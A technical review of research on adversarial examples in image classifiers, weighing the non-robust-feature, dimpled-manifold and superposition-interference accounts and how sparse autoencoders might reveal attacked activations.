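Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, argue that at least part of what ordinary attacks change must be useful for classifying real images. Suppose an accident of training led a network to rely partly on a pattern unrelated to the class in real photographs. An attack could use this pattern to fool the network, and a new network could learn it from the attacked images. But the pattern would not help on unaltered test images, so the new network should do no better than chance.

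Eric Wallace suggested in a published comment that the new network was being taught to copy the old one. Engstrom and colleagues replied that it could not be copying the weights, since the experiment also worked with other architectures. They added that if it was copying features, those features had to be useful on real images, which was their original claim. In another comment, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer described networks that learned to classify images from their high-frequency component alone, which looks meaningless to people.

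On the feature account, an attack on one network often fools another because both have learned similar patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images from the ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks designed for the ResNet-50.

### Visible features can leak into the labels

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out a flaw in the version with random labels. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is unrelated to them at first, but the attack moves it slightly towards the assigned label in every image, and a new network can learn from this small, consistent shift. Goh estimated that robust features accounted for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. This leakage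 may also be why the control with random labels scored 25.2%, well above chance.

The next-class version avoids this problem. A cat's robust feature can fall only from 1 to 0.9, so it still points to "cat" while the label is "deer". A network that relied on this feature would misclassify real cats.

A second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), objects to the definition of such features. A useful, robust feature combined with a useless, fragile pattern can formally meet it. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this, but noted that such combinations could not produce their results, because an attack would reverse only the useless part and the new network would learn to connect the robust part with the wrong label.

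### Attacks that carry nothing useful

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can also succeed without using predictive patterns. The method adds a second term to the loss that the attack minimises:

L(f, x′, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, true class)

Here f is the network under attack, and the fᵢ are ten other networks with the same architecture, trained from different random initial weights. The attack has to fool f while the other ten still give the right answer, which should rule out any pattern they have all learned. The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, using a max-norm budget of 8/255 and next-class targets for the relabelled training.

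| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After relabelled training: correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After relabelled training: next-class label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new attack almost always fooled the original network, but a new network trained on the attack's examples learned almost nothing about the true classes. These errors look like malfunctions specific to the original network.

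The results for ordinary PGD also differ from those of Ilyas and colleagues, whose new network gave the correct label far more often than the next-class one. Here the next-class label was more common. The settings differed, and a network's preference for invisible patterns over visible ones evidently depends on those settings.

Nakkiran also built a problem in which the data contain no fragile pattern. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a ResNet-18 had fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

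Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such errors exist and said they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They claimed that fixing malfunctions would not remove the vulnerability. They also saw support for their account in the finding that other networks learned nothing from attacks that did not fool them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes the errors to the way networks pack features together.

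### How common are the useless attacks?

Nakkiran had to design the attack specially, so it is unclear how often ordinary attacks produce the same kind of error. Crawford and colleagues estimated this by training four extra copies of each network from different starting weights. For each successful attack, they measured how far the copies' average output moved between the clean and the attacked image, then divided this by the typical distance between the outputs for two real images of the classes involved. A score near 1 means the copies also assign the attacked image to a different class, while a score near 0 means the attack exploits something peculiar to one network, which they call an adversarial bug.

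For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the share of successful PGD attacks that scored below 0.1 was 64.3% at a budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Very small attacks therefore often exploit quirks of a single copy, while attacks of the size most studies use nearly always change something the copies share.

Harmless changes to the attacked images also affect the two kinds of attack differently. The researchers flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured these images, as they had done with the training images. Ordinary PGD examples kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of the examples made with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label.

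Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low even when the weights change slightly, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. The average perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed at 0.013 per pixel, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. The two weaknesses can therefore change separately, which is a good reason to treat them as distinct.

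The score can be wrong in two ways. Networks with the same architecture and training data could share a malfunction, which the score would count as a feature. It would also count a pattern that truly predicts the class as a bug if only one of the networks learned it.

### A geometric explanation

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) explains the relabelled training without claiming that the perturbations contain useful patterns. Natural images occupy a thin, curved sheet (a manifold) within the space of all possible pixel values. According to the model, training first brings the decision boundary close to this sheet, then makes shallow dents in the boundary so that each training image falls on the correct side. The shortest way across the boundary is then straight off the sheet, towards images that do not occur in nature.

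Suppose the sheet is flat and lies at height 0. The network classifies anything above its boundary as a cat and anything below it as guacamole. The boundary runs at height −1 under the cats and +1 over the guacamoles. An attack moves each cat down to −2 and each guacamole up to +2, and the researchers label the lowered cats "guacamole" and the raised guacamoles "cat". A new network trained on these images has to place its boundary above the lowered cats and below the raised guacamoles. If it again leaves a gap of 1, its boundary runs at −1 and +1, as the old one did. It therefore classifies unaltered cats, at height 0, as cats, although it was never trained on a correctly labelled cat.

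To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then split PGD perturbations into a part along the sheet and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the part along the sheet was small and made changes a person could understand, such as turning the ground under an aeroplane blue to suggest a ship on the sea, but it barely affected the logits. The perpendicular part looked like noise and was almost enough by itself to change the label.

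Attacks mostly leave the sheet, but this is weak evidence on its own because nearly all directions in pixel space lead off it. Random noise therefore leaves it too, as the researchers acknowledge, and noise seldom fools a network. The model also doesn't firmly explain why attacks transfer between networks, which the researchers list as the main open problem.

Shamir and colleagues consider the two accounts complementary and suggest that non-robust features correspond to directions off the sheet. But the accounts differ, because a useful feature has to vary between classes in natural images and so can't lie entirely in directions in which those images don't vary. If the geometric account is right, an attacked image contains something that no natural image does, and the activations may show it.

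Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) take a related view in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise and altered it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real images of a class. The region they occupy has so many dimensions that it is likely to pass close to any given picture. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust.

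The figure may be high partly because of the method. The starting noise already varies in every dimension, and a short path from it to the class would preserve most of that variation. The experiment still shows that a network can assign high confidence to images that look nothing like the class, which is hard to explain if the network responds only to combinations of features that occur together in nature.

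### Do the patterns carry over to other methods and tasks?

If non-robust features are real properties of images, they should also be useful for other ways of learning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with three methods that learn without labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in missing patches, and removing noise. The researchers trained each method on images built to contain only the features an ordinary classifier uses, then fitted a linear classifier to what the method had learned.

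Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached on natural images, and took the lowest ratio among the three methods and supervised learning. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, it was 0.134 and 0.672. Attacks transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one training method.

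This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but does not refute it, because their definition requires only that a feature predict the label. A method that fills in missing patches gains little accuracy by learning a faint pattern that hardly affects the pixels, even if the pattern predicts the class perfectly.

More recent tests also find the effect in medical images and in classifiers that are not neural networks. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the relabelled training on medical datasets and again finds predictive features that an expert would not see. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reports that attacks made with a VGG-16 also reduce the accuracy of classifiers that use hand-designed counts of edge directions. These classifiers did not learn their features from data, so they can't have picked up the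 same accident of training. However, the study used only one network to make the attacks and did not test the differences for statistical significance.

Two networks can respond to the same pattern but represent it differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) shows this with two networks that compute the same function but arrange their internal activations differently. Any change to the input that fools one also fools the other, but a change made directly to the activations of one typically does not work on the other. Attacks on the input also transferred between image classifiers, while attacks on activations did not. Knowing that networks share features therefore helps little in predicting which neurons an attack will disturb.

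### Which kinds of abnormality remain?

The relabelled-training experiment measured accuracy, not neuron activity, so it limits what "abnormal" can mean but does not show what happens inside the network. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about most attacks, an attacked image will still produce different activations from the original. That difference would not indicate a fault, because the attacked image contains different predictive patterns and the network should respond to them.

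A neuron's response when its usual object is absent is only weak evidence that the neuron is misfiring. The bird-head neuron that Dong and colleagues described may detect a faint pattern that accompanies birds in real photographs, and an attack can add that pattern to an image of a truck. In that case, the neuron is responding normally and the name people gave it is inaccurate. To show a real misfire, researchers would need to find the neuron responding to something that does not predict birds in natural images, and Nakkiran's attacks are a good place to look for such a response.

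Activations could still be unlike those of any natural image. An attacked image of a truck combines the visible parts of a truck with the faint patterns of a bird, and the two may seldom occur together in nature. The patterns may also be far stronger than usual. In the checkerboard example, real dogs score −1, while an attacked cat can score −7. An attack can therefore push a useful feature to an abnormal activation, though it would not if it stopped at −1.

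The attacked image could also take an unusual route through the network, with the faint patterns activating connections that normally lead to "bird" while the visible parts keep some of the "truck" connections active. This would fit Qiu and colleagues' finding that attacked images only partly follow the typical path of the class they end up in. Each neuron could then be responding as it does to ordinary photographs, and only the combination of active neurons would be unusual.

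## Does interference between overlapping features explain the errors?

An unusual combination of ordinary features can mislead a network if it represents those features in overlapping directions. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it may need to represent thousands of properties of an image. Overlapping directions let the network represent more properties, but each active feature then slightly changes the reading of others. On this account, adversarial attacks work by making many of these small errors add up.

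### How one feature disturbs the reading of another

A feature here is a direction in a layer's activation space. Suppose feature i has the direction vᵢ, a list of numbers with an overall length of 1, and appears in an image with strength aᵢ. The layer's activations are then

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

To read feature j, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in vⱼ and adds the products. The result is

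vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is the real strength of feature j, and the sum is interference from all the other features. The overlap vⱼ · vᵢ is 0 for two directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some of the overlaps can't be zero, and the features are in superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, add a second condition to the definition, which is that the strengths must still be roughly recoverable from the activations. (An earlier version of their paper appeared in 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*.)

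Interference does little harm on natural images because most features are absent from any one image, so most terms in the sum are zero. A network can also filter out some of it by subtracting a constant from each reading and setting negative results to zero. Gorton and Lewis point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this filtering works only while the total interference stays small, and an attacker can make it large.

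Suppose a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, and an attack can change the strength of every feature by 0.02. Changing the feature itself moves its reading by 0.02. Changing the other 50 moves the reading by 50 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.1, five times as much. Goodfellow and colleagues did the same arithmetic with pixels in place of features and weights in place of overlaps.

### Four classes in two dimensions

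A small example shows how interference can produce a wrong answer. A network receives four numbers, each giving the evidence for one class, and should name the class with the most evidence. It must pass them through a layer of only two neurons, so it gives the classes the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). It then scores each class by taking the dot product of the layer's activations with that class's direction.

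| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean evidence | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | |
| Clean scores | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.40 | 1 |
| Attacked evidence | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0 | |
| Attacked scores | 0.42 | 0.44 | −0.42 | −0.44 | 2 |

The attack changes each number by at most 0.04, and class 1 still has the most evidence. But classes 1 and 3 have opposite directions, so the 0.04 of evidence for class 3 cancels part of the evidence for class 1. The score for class 1 is 0.46 − 0.04 = 0.42, just below the 0.44 for class 2.

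If the layer had four neurons, each class could have its own direction, at right angles to the others. The scores would then equal the evidence, 0.46 against 0.44, and the network would answer correctly. The attacker could still change the answer by making the evidence for class 2 stronger than the evidence for class 1, but class 2 would then be the right answer, so the result would not be an adversarial example.

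The attack moved the gap between the two scores by 0.12, from 0.10 to −0.02. Real evidence accounts for 0.08 of this, because the attack lowered the evidence for class 1 and raised the evidence for class 2 by 0.04 each. Interference accounts for the other 0.04, without which class 1 would still have scored higher. A perturbation can therefore contain patterns that predict the target class, as Ilyas and colleagues found, and still need interference to succeed.

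### Controlling the overlap in toy networks

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks adopt such arrangements by themselves. The networks were trained to copy a list of features through a layer with fewer neurons than features. With five features and two neurons, the result depended on how often each feature was zero. When features were usually nonzero, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs like the classes in the example. At 90%, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

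The networks also tended to represent features that never occurred together in opposite directions. This is efficient on the training data because the features can't interfere if only one is ever active at a time, but an attack could activate both and make them interfere.

In a network trained to copy its input without superposition, the first output depends only on the first input, with weights of (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights might be (1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, …), so an attacker can also change the first output through all the other inputs. Elhage and colleagues calculated the most effective attack on each feature, with a length of 10% of the average input, and used the most damaging one to measure vulnerability. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. But they were "hesitant to speculate" about how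 much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 100 features and 20 neurons. They trained 30 networks that differed in how often the features were zero, which controls how many features a network represents. They measured superposition as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of neurons. The length of a feature's direction is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of the squared weights is roughly the number of represented features. They then attacked each network with a single gradient step, again with a length of 10% of the average input's length.

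Vulnerability mostly rose with superposition, but it dipped sharply where the features formed opposite pairs, which the researchers had not expected. This is probably because each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker can exploit interference from only that one. The interference is also negative, so a network that sets negative readings to zero removes it whenever the feature being read is absent.

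They also tested the link in the other direction by training networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. This made the networks less vulnerable and reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. But many adversarially trained networks were more robust than their level of superposition would predict, which again suggests that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

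These networks copy their input instead of classifying it, so a successful attack increases the copying error. Changing how often features are zero also changes the inputs used to test the networks. Gorton and Lewis expected this to hide the effect of superposition more than exaggerate it, because an input with fewer active features gives an attacker fewer outputs to influence.

### What adversarial training removes

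In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same kind of toy network to find out why adversarial training has this effect. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, so that the weak ones would resemble non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at two of those levels.

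This would connect superposition to the account of Ilyas and colleagues, because a network that gives up its non-robust features has fewer features to pack in. However, the design makes the result hard to avoid. The strong features give a typical input a length of roughly 10, so an attack 10% as long has a length of about 1. No weak feature can exceed 0.2, so the attack can easily overwhelm it, and the network gains little by representing it.

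Weakness can't be the whole explanation, though. In another version of the experiment, all 100 features had the same strength, and adversarial training still dropped more of them than ordinary training did.

### Conflicting evidence from image classifiers

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real image classifier, so researchers can't count them as they do in a toy network. According to *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs*, the evidence for superposition is indirect even in large language models, and comes mainly from the success of sparse autoencoders in finding interpretable directions.

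Gorton and Lewis therefore used the error of sparse autoencoders as an indirect measure of superposition, reasoning that activations are harder to rebuild when a network packs in more features. They took ResNet-18 classifiers trained on ImageNet, either without adversarial training or with attacks of one of three sizes, and trained autoencoders to rebuild each network's activations from a fixed number of features per input (8, 16 or 32). The error was lower for more robust networks, so these networks probably had less superposition. Attacked images also activated more autoencoder features than clean ones, as the superposition account predicts.

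The lower error has at least one other possible explanation, which the researchers did not think of. If fewer features are active on each input, 16 features will rebuild the activations more accurately, even if the network can represent as many features as before and their directions overlap just as much.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure and found that adversarial training can increase superposition. They also begin with a sparse autoencoder, but they calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation across many inputs. The effective number of features is then

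F = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 70% of the total and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the level of superposition.

The effect of adversarial training depended on the task and the network. The effective number of features up to doubled with two classes but fell by up to 60% with ten. Single-layer networks with 8 neurons or filters lost features on every task, while the widest gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the effective number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the deep layers. In a ResNet-18 a quarter as wide, the deep layers did not gain features.

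Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity uses more features to resist attacks, while one short of capacity uses fewer. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, since ImageNet has far more classes than CIFAR-10 and leaves the same architecture with less spare capacity. The two studies also measured different things. F rises if a network spreads its activation more evenly over the same features, and it does not measure how much the features' directions overlap. A robust network could therefore have more features, arranged so that their overlap does less harm.

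The results still show that more robust networks don't always have less superposition. But whether superposition makes image classifiers vulnerable, the main causal question, remains open because both studies changed a network's robustness and observed its features. Researchers would have to change the amount of superposition and test whether robustness changes as a result, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge they had no way to do in a real network.

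### Calculating the best attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues came closer to such a test by building networks where they could set the amount of overlap. Their toy task is a larger version of the four-class example. Most inputs are zero, and each class has one or more inputs as evidence for it. The correct answer is the class whose inputs have the largest total. The network multiplies the input x by a matrix Wₑ to get the activations h of a narrow layer, then scores class c as w_c · h, where w_c is the readout direction for that class.

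The researchers could recalculate the correct class from the totals after any perturbation, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

To turn class j into class k, an attack δ has to raise the score of k relative to that of j. After the attack, the gap between them is

(w_k − w_j) · h + (w_k − w_j) · Wₑδ

The attack can't affect the first term. The second equals δ · g, where g = Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j). For a perturbation of fixed length, this product is largest when δ points in the same direction as g, so the best attack is

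δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The attack therefore changes the evidence for each class in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and w_k − w_j. In the four-class example, w₂ − w₁ is (−1, 1), so the changes should be in the proportions (−1, +1, +1, −1). The attack in the table follows this pattern except for class 4, whose evidence is zero and can't go lower. If all four directions were at right angles to each other, the proportions would be (−1, +1, 0, 0), and the attack would not change the evidence for classes 3 and 4.

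The researchers used cosine similarity to compare the formula's perturbations with those that PGD found. It is 1 for two perturbations in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. For random perturbations, it was 0.00. Adding a ReLU to the output hardly changed the results.

This agreement confirms that the formula describes the attacks, but not that the attacks depend on interference. PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the gap between two scores is exactly the direction in the formula. The similarity would therefore be high even in a network without superposition.

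Removing the overlap is a better test. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples. In networks trained so that one class had to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs unchanged.

They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured accuracy under attack.

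| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Layer with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy drops steeply along each row, but the number of classes also rises, and with more classes the top two are more likely to be close. This may explain the drop from 98.7% to 92.0% in the first column, where the network goes from two classes to five and doesn't need superposition in either case. Comparing the two rows helps to separate the two effects. Accuracy was 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions, but 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions. The second network was far more robust despite having more classes, so crowding evidently matters a great deal in this task.

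However, two networks with the same number of classes per dimension can respond differently to an attack. Suppose three classes share two dimensions, and the first two have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the third direction is halfway between them, it overlaps equally with both, so the best attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If the third direction is instead halfway between (1, 0) and (0, −1), the same attack lowers the evidence for class 3 more than it changes the evidence for class 1 or class 2.

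### Why an attack on one network fools another

If overlaps determine the best attack, it should be the same for any two networks with the same overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues proved this for their linear networks. Rotating all the directions in the narrow layer together changes every activation but preserves the angles between the directions, so the formula gives the same perturbation.

They then changed which inputs tended to be active together in the training data. For each version, they compared 45 pairs of networks that started from different random weights.

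- When the inputs were independent, networks arranged their classes in different ways, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another.
- When inputs came in pairs that were active together, the networks gave paired features directions at right angles but arranged the rest freely, and 33% of attacks transferred.
- When the classes formed a circle in which neighbours were often active together, nearly all networks learned the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

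Two of these linear networks that differ only by a rotation compute the same function, so attacks must transfer between them. The more useful finding is that regularities in the data push separately trained networks towards the same arrangement of features. This could explain why real networks share weaknesses, even if not every shared weakness is a predictive pattern in the images.

In image classifiers too, the overlaps between class directions were much alike across networks trained from different random weights, and similar classes, such as cat and dog, tended to lie close together. But this depended on some classes being hard for the networks to distinguish. When the researchers started from a large pretrained vision transformer that classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, the classes ended up about equally spaced, in a different order each time. If attacks transfer because of shared overlaps,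 they should transfer less well between these networks, which would be worth testing.

### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

To test the account on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this layer had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. For each successful attack, they estimated how far the perturbation pushes each class's score, using the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels. They compared these estimates with the push that the overlaps predict, w_c · (w_target − w_source) for each class c.

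They left out the source and target classes, since any successful attack lowers the source's score relative to the target's. For the remaining classes, the average correlation between the two lists was 0.89 with 2 dimensions and fell to 0.16 with 10. For example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Two other kinds of network, a ResNet-50 and an MLP-Mixer, showed the same trend.

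Part of this correlation follows from the network's architecture. If only two numbers reach the final layer, an attack can change the ten class scores only by changing those two numbers, so the scores must change together in a pattern set by the class directions. The result shows that an attack's side effects follow the overlaps, but not that the attack needed the overlaps to succeed.

Networks can crowd their features together even without a narrow layer. The researchers trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps weights small. The final representation had 384 dimensions, but with the weakest penalty, 29 accounted for 95% of its variation. With the strongest, 6 did, and the correlation between the predicted and actual pushes rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The researchers suggest that ordinary weight decay may make networks easier to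 attack, but the experiment doesn't establish this because they measured the pattern of the attacks, not how often they succeeded.

### Little interference, same vulnerability

A narrow layer also reduces the network's capacity, which might make the network fragile for reasons unrelated to interference. To check this, Stevinson and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 transformers on images with ordinary damage, such as blur, noise and fog, and on images attacked with a budget of 2/255. The table also gives the average size of the overlap between class directions in networks of the same design.

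| Dimensions | Average overlap | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on damaged images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Accuracy on damaged images rises and falls with accuracy on clean images, while accuracy under attack is low at every width. The researchers conclude that adversarial vulnerability is not simply a result of low capacity.

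However, the same figures are a problem for the interference account, because reducing interference between the classes gave these networks no visible protection. The average overlap falls by four-fifths from the first row to the last, but accuracy under attack hardly improves. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, the network with the most overlap still classified about 20% correctly during it, and the network with the least overlap about 15%.

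Features in earlier layers may still overlap in all four networks, and an attack could exploit that interference before the signal reaches the narrow layer. The researchers couldn't check whether this happens, because they knew the feature directions only in the final layer. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary. Their toy networks support that claim well. In the image classifiers, something other than overlap between classes must be enough for attacks to succeed.

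### Other explanations for the link

A network that represents more features also gives an attacker more features to manipulate, so the vulnerability that Elhage and colleagues measured could have risen with the number of features even if the overlaps did no harm. The later toy experiments answer much of this objection. Attacks stopped using a class once its direction was at right angles to the rest, even though the number of classes had not changed. Ten classes in five dimensions were also much less vulnerable than eight classes in two.

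Another problem with the measure of features per dimension is that it depends on the size of the weights. In many classifiers with ReLUs and no added constants, doubling a layer's weights quadruples the measure, even though it only doubles the final scores and leaves every answer the same. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues don't have this problem because they use the same weights to compress the features and to restore them, so doubling the weights would make the restored features four times too large. But the measure can't be carried over to ordinary classifiers, which is one reason Bereska and colleagues developed another.

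Layer width could also affect robustness, because standard software gives narrow layers larger random starting weights than wide ones. If networks with more features per dimension were also narrower, their starting weights could explain some of the difference in robustness. Gorton and Lewis avoided this problem by using 30 networks that all had 100 features and 20 neurons and differed only in how often the features were zero.

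In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained more than 1,200 residual networks and found that deep, narrow ones were more robust than shallow, wide ones that needed the same amount of computation. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the interference account. If narrow layers have to crowd their features more, and crowding makes a network vulnerable, the deep, narrow networks should have been less robust.

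One defense of the interference account is that a deep network may spread its features over more layers, so its narrow layers need not be more crowded. But each layer still has to pass on any information about the image that later layers use, and a narrow layer has fewer neurons to carry it. Neither argument is decisive without measurements of superposition in these networks.

The networks that Huang and colleagues compared were also all adversarially trained. *NERO-Net (2026)* points out that this makes it hard to judge how much robustness comes from the architecture itself. This matters especially here because adversarial training changes the number of features, and Bereska and colleagues found that whether the number rises or falls depends on the network's width. Depth may also help for reasons unrelated to superposition. The comparison therefore weakens the claim that interference is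 the main cause of adversarial examples, but it does not rule out interference as a contributing cause.

### Ordinary features in an unnatural combination

If interference does cause an error, the combination of features is abnormal. In the four-class example, evidence of 0.04 for class 3 and evidence of 0.46 for class 1 are each unremarkable alone. The network gives the two classes opposite directions because they seldom occur together in its training data, and the attack makes them occur together.

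This differs from the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which the network responds to patterns that really predict the wrong class. Here, evidence for class 3 helps class 2 to win even though it is not evidence for class 2. A bird neuron could misfire in the same way, by adding up small contributions from many features unrelated to birds. Each contribution would be a normal response to something in the altered image.

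In the ordinary toy network that Gorton and Lewis examined, a clean input activated a few features that barely interfered with each other, while an attacked input activated many that did interfere. In the adversarially trained toy network, both kinds of input activated only a few features.

The unnatural combination may be visible in the evidence that enters a layer but not in the layer's activations, where the interference happens. In the four-class example, the attacked input produces the activations (0.42, 0.44). An ordinary input with evidence of 0.42 for class 1, 0.44 for class 2 and none for the others would produce the same activations. Anyone who looked only at the two neurons would see a normal example of class 2, because the layer has discarded the information that class 3 was present.

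Wider layers discard less information, so an unusual combination of features could leave more of a trace in them. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks that exploit superposition to fall outside the range of natural data, because natural images do not activate features in the combinations that produce the most interference. They infer this from how features are arranged and have not measured how rare the combinations in attacked photographs are.

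## Should the change be read in single neurons or in learned features?

To check whether an attack activates features in an unnatural combination, researchers need to know which features an image activates. They can read individual neurons, but a neuron that responds to several unrelated things is hard to interpret. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a much larger learned dictionary. An attack that seems to change the neurons in no clear pattern might then turn out to change a few features with clear meanings.

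### How a sparse autoencoder works

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a standard design with two steps. An encoder turns a layer's activations h into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation ĥ:

f = ReLU( W_enc (h − b_dec) + b_enc )

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The SAE learns the matrices W and the constants b. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

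‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so the SAE tends to describe each input with only a few. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most, as they do with neurons.

To test whether a feature affects the network's answer, Stevens and colleagues change its strength, decode the altered list to get ĥ′, and pass this to the later layers:

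h′ = ĥ′ + (h − ĥ)

The term in brackets is what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Adding it back means that only the chosen feature changes. On an attacked image, however, this term may contain part of the disturbance, which would remain even if every feature were reset to its clean strength.

An SAE can also misrepresent an attack because it learns only from the activations in its training data. If an attack moves the activations in a direction that hardly varies in those data, the SAE is unlikely to have learned a feature for it. It will then miss the change or represent it as a mixture of features that stand for other things. The ReLU can also hide small changes, because it sets negative totals to zero. If an attack raises a feature's total from −0.3 to −0.1, the feature's strength is zero both before and after.

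Inputs can differ from an SAE's training data without any attack. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) used captioned pictures to train SAEs on LLaVA-Next, a language model that answers questions about images. When they replaced the image activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks fell only slightly. When they also replaced the text activations, accuracy fell to near chance. They suggest this happened because the multiple-choice questions were too different from the training captions.

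### An attack that people can read

To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the image with a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a tabby cat", and picks the closest match. An attacker can fool it by writing "tiger" on a picture of something else. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues described these typographic attacks in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They also found neurons in CLIP that respond to a concept whether it appears in a photograph, a drawing or a written word.

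Such an attack can work without any neuron misfiring, because the word really is in the picture and the neuron responds to it as usual. The mistake is that the written word counts too much towards the answer.

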